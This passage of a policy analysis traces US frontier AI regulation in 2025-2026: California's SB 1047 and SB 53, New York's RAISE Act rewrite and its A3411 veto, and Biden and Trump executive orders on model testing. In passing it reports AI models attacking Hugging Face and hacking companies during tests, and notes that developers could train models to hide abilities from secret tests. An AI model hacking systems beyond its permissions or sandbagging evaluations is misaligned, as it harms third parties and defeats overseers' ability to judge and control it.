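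But the experts' report does not explain SB 53's largest omissions. The working group called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing key tools for transparency. The legislature copied that sentence almost word for word into SB 53's findings but left out third-party evaluations. The parts of SB 53 that most closely follow the report, including published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, were already in SB 1047.

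Without audits, the state has few ways to verify what developers tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, pointed out that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

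The veto also delayed regulation. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, with audits from 2026. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right that its reporting rule was more likely to apply than SB 53's, since it included critical failures of technical controls and did not require an injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or of a highly destructive attack on critical infrastructure.

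Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack is less clear. A report within 72 hours would have come too late, but an auditor might have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring beforehand. The outside investigators of the attack worked on OpenAI's terms. They examined only June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would also have chosen and paid its auditor, but the bill would have required the auditor to examine the company's compliance.

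SB 1047 might not have survived intact if Newsom had signed it, since it had stronger opponents than the Colorado law that legislators delayed and then replaced. Even so, the compromise gave up more than the experts' findings required. On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked state agencies to study independent audits, a kill switch and a broader definition of reportable incidents, all of which SB 1047 had contained.

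## New York's RAISE Act: a signature in exchange for a rewrite, 2025 to 2026

New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, and legislators accepted most of her proposal in exchange for some improvements. She signed the RAISE Act on December 19, less than three months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The rewritten law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

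### The bill that passed in June

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. When Bores introduced it, he wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators dropped the third-party review and the whistleblower protections before the final votes. Bores's office said state labor law already provided most of those protections.

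An earlier Senate version of the bill included an audit requirement and whistleblower protections, but the bill that reached Hochul did not. Some later accounts blame her for these cuts. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley, says the amended law dropped both provisions.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. They had to publish a safety protocol and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon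 of mass destruction or from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included a company's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and testing.

The bill also covered some cheaper models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Sponsors wanted this clause to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, according to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. A distilled model counted if its computing power cost more than $5 million, but its developer still had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so the clause might not have reached those companies.

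The Senate passed the bill by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 on June 12, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

### Six months of lobbying

New York legislators customarily hold a bill until the governor asks for it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* cites a ban on noncompete agreements that passed in June 2023. Hochul did not request that bill until December 22, and then vetoed it. The same custom gave opponents of the RAISE Act half a year to lobby her.

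Industry groups quickly sought a veto. *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (Hedger, 2025), a June 17 letter to Hochul from the technology trade association NetChoice, said the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and misplace liability on developers. Six days later, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) reported that the industry also wanted vetoes of bills on health data and social media, and that Hochul might negotiate changes instead. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York.

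In December, a political group called Leading the Future began running advertisements against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The advertisements claimed the RAISE Act would "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

The bill's supporters lobbied too. In a letter published by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, parents compared the industry's opposition with its earlier resistance to social media rules (*Parents Letter to Gov Hochul*, 2025). Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign.

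One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that Leading the Future had scared the governor, but called this a gut reaction. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. It is better established that AI companies had asked her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, and that she did so. She may have gone further than the local industry wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, had told negotiators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

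### Take it or leave it

The bill reached Hochul on December 9, when she had 161 other bills on her desk, according to the post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*. Axios reported that she sent it back to legislators the same day with the original text crossed out and replaced with language nearly identical to SB 53. She had until December 20 to act.

One source told Lapowsky that Hochul's message was "take it or leave it." Hochul treated the draft as her best offer, and legislators felt unable to accept it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they refused.

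Two days after she sent the draft, President Trump issued his order threatening to sue states that regulated AI. This probably made a veto less attractive to Hochul, a Democrat, because it would have looked like doing what Trump wanted. Bores later said that he, Gounardes and Hochul reached their agreement the week of the signing, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*.

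The table compares the June bill, Hochul's draft and the final law. The New York State Senate publishes the text of the final law. The details of Hochul's draft come from reporters whose sources had read it.

| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Final law, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, costing over $100 million; distilled models costing over $5 million | California's definition; no distilled models | More than 10^26 operations, including later training; no minimum cost; no distilled models |
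| Companies with full duties | Over $100 million spent in total on training compute | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction | No restriction; company publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of learning of an incident or having reason to believe in one | Within 15 days, once an incident has definitely happened | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident happened or having reason to believe so; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
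| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make rules | None | None reported | Office can write rules to carry out the law and consider new reporting duties |

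### What legislators won back

The 72-hour deadline is the most visible concession, but it applies to fewer events than it would have under the June bill. That bill covered model theft, unauthorized use, critical failures of safety controls, and models acting without a user's request, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which in most cases requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

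California did not require a report of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, so a similar attack in 2027 would probably not trigger New York's reporting deadline either. The June definition, like SB 1047's, would have given regulators a better argument for requiring a report.

The new office could matter more in the long run. It can write rules without waiting for another bill, and the law allows it to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what a company did after an incident. California's law gives no comparable power to the agency that receives its reports. The Department of Financial Services also has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity at financial companies, as the law firm DWT points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

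The office's rules must implement the law, so it probably could not bring back the ban on releasing dangerous models. In September 2026, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The law does not mention a kill switch, and a company would have good grounds to argue that requiring one needs new legislation.

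Large developers will fund the office, each paying a share of its costs. They must also file a statement that names their main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Neither the June bill nor SB 53 contained this system.

Legislators also changed some of California's wording. A company's safety framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" various risks, where Hochul's draft said "approaches". The change is small but useful, because a company could describe its approach to a risk without saying what it does about it.

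The sponsors did not win back the ban on dangerous releases or the test based on spending. City & State noted that many developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little or no revenue. Under the final law, such a company could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a safety framework. It would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, which the June bill did not require of smaller companies.

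The California text was stronger than the June bill in a few other ways, including a lower casualty threshold and required regular reports to the state on models used internally. Even so, Berman and Oberfield thought the deal did not go substantively further than SB 53. Gounardes called New York's law the strongest in the country. His claim is defensible on reporting deadlines, repeat fines and rulemaking, but California protects some AI safety employees who report dangers, and New York's law has no such provision.

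### The approval memorandum and the eight-day law

In her approval memorandum, Hochul mainly objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". She and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications", which DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces. She listed standardized safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive them. She also said that if someone else had modified a developer's model, the developer could explain in an incident report what it did not know.

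Her complaint had some merit. The June bill required companies to adopt "appropriate safeguards" without defining them, while the final law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. But "clarifications" was a misleading word for a bill that repealed and replaced the entire original article. When Hochul described the agreement, she did not mention that it would remove the ban on dangerous releases, cut the already specific fines by 90% and exempt companies with little revenue.

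The memorandum also does not describe the final law precisely. Hochul wrote that the 72 hours would begin when a company determined that an incident had happened. Under the law, they also begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. The law has no separate provision on models that others have modified.

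Legislators introduced the amending bill in January 2026. The Senate passed it on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

By then the original law had taken effect. It was due to start 90 days after it became law, on March 19, and the amending bill did not reach Hochul until March 20. For eight days, New York had a ban on deploying dangerous frontier models and fines of up to $30 million. Nobody appears to have tried to enforce them. The amending act then moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

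On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, and by then the new office had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### What if legislators had refused?

If legislators had rejected her terms, Hochul would have had to veto the bill, let it become law unchanged or make a better offer.

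The legislature had enough votes on paper to override a veto. An override requires two thirds of each chamber, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, and the bill had passed in June with well over that in both. But overrides are rare in New York, and most members belonged to Hochul's party.

Legislators could also have passed the bill again in 2026. They had another year before the legislature's term ended, unlike the sponsors of the repair law in 2022. Hochul was seeking reelection in November 2026, so a second bill would have forced her to decide again during or just after her campaign. But frontier developers would have had no duties under New York law in the meantime, and Congress might have preempted state laws before the legislature could finish.

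Legislators could have taken a more confrontational approach by accepting the deal, waiting for Hochul to sign and then refusing to pass the amendments. According to MultiState, no legislature has dared to break such an agreement. Hochul had negotiated changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any earlier governor, so she would have had many chances to retaliate.

The sponsors' choice looks reasonable given these risks. They might have won more by holding out, because Hochul also had reasons to avoid a veto. But she had already retreated from 15 days to 72 hours and agreed to a new office, which suggests the sponsors had used much of their leverage.

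### Aligned laws, written in private

Supporters of Hochul's method can point out that developers that already comply with SB 53 can use most of the same documents in New York, and that they have a year's experience before the second law begins. Tech:NYC said in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) that aligning the two laws would reduce patchwork policy and create clearer expectations. Large companies will still have to meet New York's faster deadline, but they won't have to write a second kind of safety plan.

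Agreeing to sign a bill in exchange for changes can also prevent a veto. A governor who could only sign or veto the RAISE Act as passed might have rejected it, as Newsom rejected SB 1047, and its supporters would have had to start again.

But aligning New York's law with California's has less value if the second law adds almost nothing. SB 53 already applied to the large developers Hochul's draft would have covered. Lapowsky noted that the draft's main addition would have been letting New York's attorney general punish violations too, and one source saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill. That judgment was too harsh even for the draft, because New York could have enforced the rules if California's officials did not. It is less true of the final law, which requires faster reports and sets up a rulemaking office. Still, companies that complain about conflicting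 state laws have a strong interest in making the weakest acceptable law the model for every other state.

The process is harder to defend. Legislators debated and amended the June bill in public before voting on it. Hochul then rewrote it in a draft that the public learned about from leaks, and a few people settled the terms in about ten days. Lobbyists with access to the governor's office could follow such negotiations more easily than voters or the bill's supporters in the legislature could. The memorandum did not make up for this, because it left out the changes that weakened the bill most.

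The legislature published the amending bill and voted on it, though the Assembly's vote came more than two months after the deal. Members could have objected, but by then the governor had signed the original bill on the understanding that they would not. In California, Wiener and Newsom's office also worked out much of SB 53 in private, but legislators voted on the final wording before Newsom signed it and could have rejected it without breaking a promise.

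New York could keep the advantages of conditional signatures while making them more open. For example, the governor could publish and explain each proposed change when sending it to the bill's sponsors. That would have been easy with the RAISE Act, since Hochul's staff had already marked up the text.

### The 2026 veto of AI accuracy warnings

On November 20, 2026, Hochul vetoed a different AI bill, A3411, without offering a rewrite. The bill would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output might be inaccurate.

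Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, both Democrats from Queens, introduced the bill after Meta's AI system invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators in 2024. Both sponsors were among those accused, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The Assembly passed the bill in January 2026. The Senate passed it 58 to 2 on March 9, according to PRIA's *Requires notices on generative artificial intelligence systems*.

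The sponsors had already softened the bill considerably. The original would have required a warning that output might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" and set a penalty of $25,000. The final version required only a clear and conspicuous notice about accuracy, with a $1,000 fine for each user who did not receive it, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*. A service that failed to warn a million users could still, in theory, owe $1 billion, far more than the RAISE Act's maximum for a single violation.

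ChatGPT already displayed such a warning, but Grok had one only in its terms of service. Trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, as did Netflix and the Motion Picture Association.

The American Fintech Council's letter to Hochul, *NY* (2026), objected to a "one-size-fits-all notice" for everything from public chatbots to internal office tools. The council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, argued that people would learn to ignore a warning they saw constantly. It also pointed out that the bill did not explain how a voice system without a screen should display the notice.

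CCIA, a technology trade association, made similar points in its *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026) and added that a mandatory warning could be unconstitutional "compelled speech". It also objected to the word "inappropriate" and a duty to "consistently apprise" users, but legislators had removed both before passing the bill.

Hochul's reasons were close to the industry's. She wrote that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might "present constitutional and pragmatic challenges". She was particularly concerned that it would cover artistic or expressive material not meant to be factual. The fintech council's letter also used the phrase "one-size-fits-all", but the phrase is too common to show that she copied it.

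Her free-speech argument is stronger for some products than for others. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people or companies deliver a message. But in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. A federal district court had upheld New York's law requiring stores to disclose when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price, though that case was on appeal when A3411 passed.

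Few people would dispute that a chatbot may answer factual questions incorrectly, so a short notice saying so would have a good chance of surviving a challenge. The same notice makes little sense on a tool that generates a dragon for a film. Legislators could have fixed this by limiting the bill to systems that answer questions, or by exempting fiction and visual effects.

That makes the veto puzzling. Hochul decided A3411 in a batch of 61 bills and negotiated chapter amendments for at least five of the others, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). An exemption for creative work would have been a much smaller change than the one she demanded for the RAISE Act. She may have thought that the bill's problems with voice systems and internal tools needed a new draft, or she may have given it a lower priority.

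Four days after the veto, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys that use AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*), so the veto did not reflect a general reluctance to regulate AI. Vanel said he hoped to work out a compromise on the warnings with her office in 2027, when a newly elected legislature will have to start with a new bill.

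## Presidents make AI policy by executive order, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, Congress had not sent a president a bill regulating frontier models, so federal policy on them came mainly from executive orders. In October 2023, President Biden used one to make the largest developers report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, and none of his main AI orders requires a company to test a model or report on it. In December 2025, he tried to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2026, as models became better at hacking, he invited companies to let the government examine new models before release.

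| Order | Legal basis | Duties on AI companies | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, October 30, 2023 | Defense Production Act and emergency powers for the duties on companies | Report large training runs, safety tests and computing clusters | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Trump, January 23, 2025 | President's general authority | None | Agencies reviewed Biden's policies; AI Action Plan in July 2025 |
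| Trump, December 11, 2025 | President's general authority | None; aimed at states | Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado |
| Trump, June 2, 2026 | President's general authority | None; companies may offer models for review | Officials finished a testing framework in August but did not publish it |
| Trump, September 29, 2026 | President's general authority | None | Agencies must call AI "super intelligence" |

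### Biden makes developers report

The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of Biden's order, fills 36 pages, mostly with instructions to government agencies. Section 4.2 also affected private companies, giving the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any that were developing, or planned to develop, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security.

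Companies had to describe their training runs and how they protected them from theft. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers set during training, which a thief would need to copy the model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

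Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Governor Newsom later criticized SB 1047 for ignoring small specialized models, but Biden's order had already covered some of these models. Companies only had to give the government information, and they could still release a model that did badly in its tests.

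Section 4.2 drew its authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the president put defense contracts ahead of a supplier's other orders and collect information about industries that the military depends on.

Commerce had used the second power for decades to survey defense suppliers. Biden went further by seeking continuing reports about commercial products that the military might never buy. Supporters could argue that a model able to help build a biological weapon matters to national defense whoever buys it. No court ruled on whether the power reached that far, because no company sued before Trump revoked the order.

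Biden used another legal basis for cloud computing companies. In a message to Congress printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, he relied on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. He wanted cloud providers to keep records and file reports on foreign customers, including those who rented computers to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

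By the end of January 2024, the White House had announced that Commerce had compelled leading developers to report safety test results. Commerce proposed two permanent rules that year, the cloud rule in January and one requiring quarterly reports from developers in September, but had finished neither when Biden left office. Officials also signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for publishing the test results.

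### Trump revokes the order and reviews its policies

Trump revoked Biden's order along with dozens of others. This removed the basis for the reporting program, but some of the guidance and policies that agencies had spent nearly 15 months writing under the order remained. In a second order three days later, Trump told officials to review and freeze any policies that came from Biden's order, according to Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025), and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its instructions to agencies on using AI.

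The new order, reproduced in the Federal Register (2025), made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which they published in July 2025.

That month Trump also barred the federal government from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This was a purchasing rule, so it affected only companies that wanted to sell to the federal government. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's list of its orders, includes others on pediatric cancer research and the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in government science.

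### Congress declines to stop the states

With Biden's order gone, most of the pressure on developers came from states. In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass the year's main tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senate rules limit budget bills to provisions that affect federal money, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

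Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with more exceptions. Blackburn abandoned it within about a day, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count exaggerates how united senators were, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Republican leaders tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill that autumn but again could not get enough support.

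### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He cited only the general authority of the Constitution and federal law, and told agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws.

He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose part of their share of a $42 billion broadband program, the money left over after paying for new networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

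Trump also assigned tasks to two regulators, according to the order's text in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025). The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national standard for AI model reporting and disclosure that "preempts conflicting State laws". It had to begin within 90 days after Commerce published its list, so any delay at Commerce would delay the commission too. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require a model to change truthful answers.

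Finally, Trump told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The law firm Moore & Van Allen listed the subjects the bill was to leave to the states, including child safety and each state's own use of AI. Those exceptions applied only to the proposed bill and did not limit which laws the task force could challenge.

The order's tools are weaker than they sound. It told the task force to consider arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument would be difficult to make against a law such as SB 53, which treats a company the same way wherever it is headquartered. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

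The funding threat has a different problem. The Constitution gives Congress control over spending, so an agency can add only the funding conditions Congress has allowed. Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the broadband program in 2021. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove almost exactly this condition. A state that lost money would have a strong case, though it might wait years for a final ruling.

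### What the order achieved

The order's clearest result in court was the agreed pause in enforcing Colorado's AI law, which left the interstate commerce theory untested. As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have won a ruling against any state's frontier AI law.

State legislatures mostly kept legislating on AI. New York went ahead with the RAISE Act, and Connecticut and Illinois adopted their own AI laws. In a June review of federal policy, the law firm Pillsbury noted that states were still legislating. The administration had more influence over Republicans. In early 2026, Utah's legislature let a transparency bill for frontier developers die after the White House told legislative leaders it opposed the bill, although the bill might have failed anyway.

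The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for AI. According to Pillsbury, members of both parties released a draft in early June that would create federal rules and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Congress had not enacted preemption by early December. The threat of federal lawsuits can discourage cautious legislators, but California and New York had already shown they would risk being sued.

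### The June 2026 order on testing models before release

Trump's next major order moved him closer to Biden's concerns. He was due to sign a draft on May 21, 2026, but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a reduced version in private on June 2, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

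Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* quoted language in both versions of the order that ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The main difference it found was that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model, while the final order gave it 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) judged the final order more favorable to industry.

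The review begins with classified tests of how well a model can hack. Agencies including the National Security Agency use the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials can use that time to look for ways the model might help attackers or defenders. The developer can decline to take part, and can release the model whatever the officials find.

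The order's mandatory parts bind only government agencies. Officials had 30 days to strengthen the security of military and national security networks, and a group led by the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service noted that Trump provided no new money for this work and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

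*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presented the order as a sharp change of direction. It was a change in one respect, because Trump had accepted that the government should see some models before the public does. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. But Biden-era agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the government such access.

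Trump had not changed his mind about regulation, though. In the opening section of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he credited American success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials also contrasted what they called Biden's top-down approach with Trump's cooperation with industry.

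The new review is also narrower than Biden's reporting rule, which covered safety tests in general. A model that could give expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service described a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

It also saw a risk of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers. BGR thought the voluntary arrangement was a workable starting point. A voluntary arrangement is reasonable for a company that already wants the government's help, but the developers most likely to refuse are those whose models most need checking.

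Companies had reasons to cooperate. The government is a large customer and can pressure developers in other ways. By July 2026, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, an action the Congressional Research Service contrasted with the voluntary review. A developer might therefore prefer 30 days of testing to a dispute after release.

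### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Officials had until August 1 to turn the order into a working system. On August 3, a White House official said they had finalized the tests, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The announcement came after Anthropic disclosed the week before that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and after OpenAI reported its models' attack on Hugging Face.

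The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day. The official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details either, and the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

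Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the documents, alleging that secrecy could hide corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

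Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them or to hide an ability, and attackers might learn from them. Those risks do not explain why the public cannot see the rest of the framework, such as what officials do when a model proves dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposed ways to strengthen the order, argued that the country should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the review has delayed or changed any release.

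### The "super intelligence" order and the industry accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Agencies must use the new name in letters, websites and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The order has no safety requirements. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

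The more important document that day was not an order. Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks
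- An internal team to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of them

On paper, this is stronger than SB 53, which California passed only after its sponsor gave up independent audits. But no agency can fine a company for breaking the accord itself. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance spoke the same day about the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

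State law could make some of these promises enforceable. California can seek a fine if a company breaks a promise it included in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission could also treat a broken public promise as deceptive, though Trump's appointees lead the agency.

Biden had started similarly. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised him to have their models tested internally and externally before release. Three months later, he issued a binding reporting rule. Trump's accord allows for later "laws or regulations" but commits nobody to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump, the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

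### Signing statements on AI

Congress has not passed an AI safety requirement for developers, so no president appears to have used a signing statement to dispute one. Most of the AI provisions Congress has passed are in the annual defense acts and concern how the military studies, buys and manages AI. In his signing statement on the December 2025 defense act, Trump mainly objected to requirements that presidents give Congress information. Such an objection could still affect AI policy if a president used it to withhold a required report on military AI.

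### Are executive orders a good way to regulate AI?

The best argument for executive orders is speed. Officials finished the 2026 testing framework two months after Trump signed the order. New York's RAISE Act, by comparison, passed in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. A president can respond to a new danger within weeks, even when Congress cannot agree.

Orders are also easy to adjust. Biden told the Commerce Department to set its own reporting threshold and update it as needed, while California's legislature has to pass a bill to change the threshold in SB 53. This matters because the AI models that deserve attention can change within a year. A president can also base an order on classified knowledge about cyberattacks that a state agency would not have.

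But presidents have moved quickly mostly when they asked little of companies. Biden got his first reports within about three months, but his administration could not finish a permanent reporting rule in the following 12 months. To make a binding rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and show that a statute allows it. Trump avoided that work in 2026 by making the review voluntary, which left him no power over a company that refuses.

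The other major weakness of executive orders is that a later president can reverse them. Biden's reporting program ended before it had produced a permanent rule, and a future president could end Trump's review just as quickly. This is sometimes an advantage, since a bad order is easier to remove than a bad statute. But it mostly hurts safety testing, because companies have less reason to build expensive systems for rules that may last only until the next election.

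Parts of Biden's order survived its revocation. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in the June 2026 order resembled those in Biden's. The threshold of 10^26 operations also survived, because California and New York had written it into state laws that Trump cannot revoke.

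## California takes up vetoed proposals again, 2025 to 2026

On October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed two other AI bills. SB 7 would have limited how employers use automated systems to manage workers, and AB 1064 would have restricted children's access to chatbots that might harm them. In September 2026 he signed new laws on both subjects. That month he also asked experts whether California should require outside auditors and a way to shut down frontier models, both of which he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. The experts recommended both in November, less than seven weeks before the end of his term.

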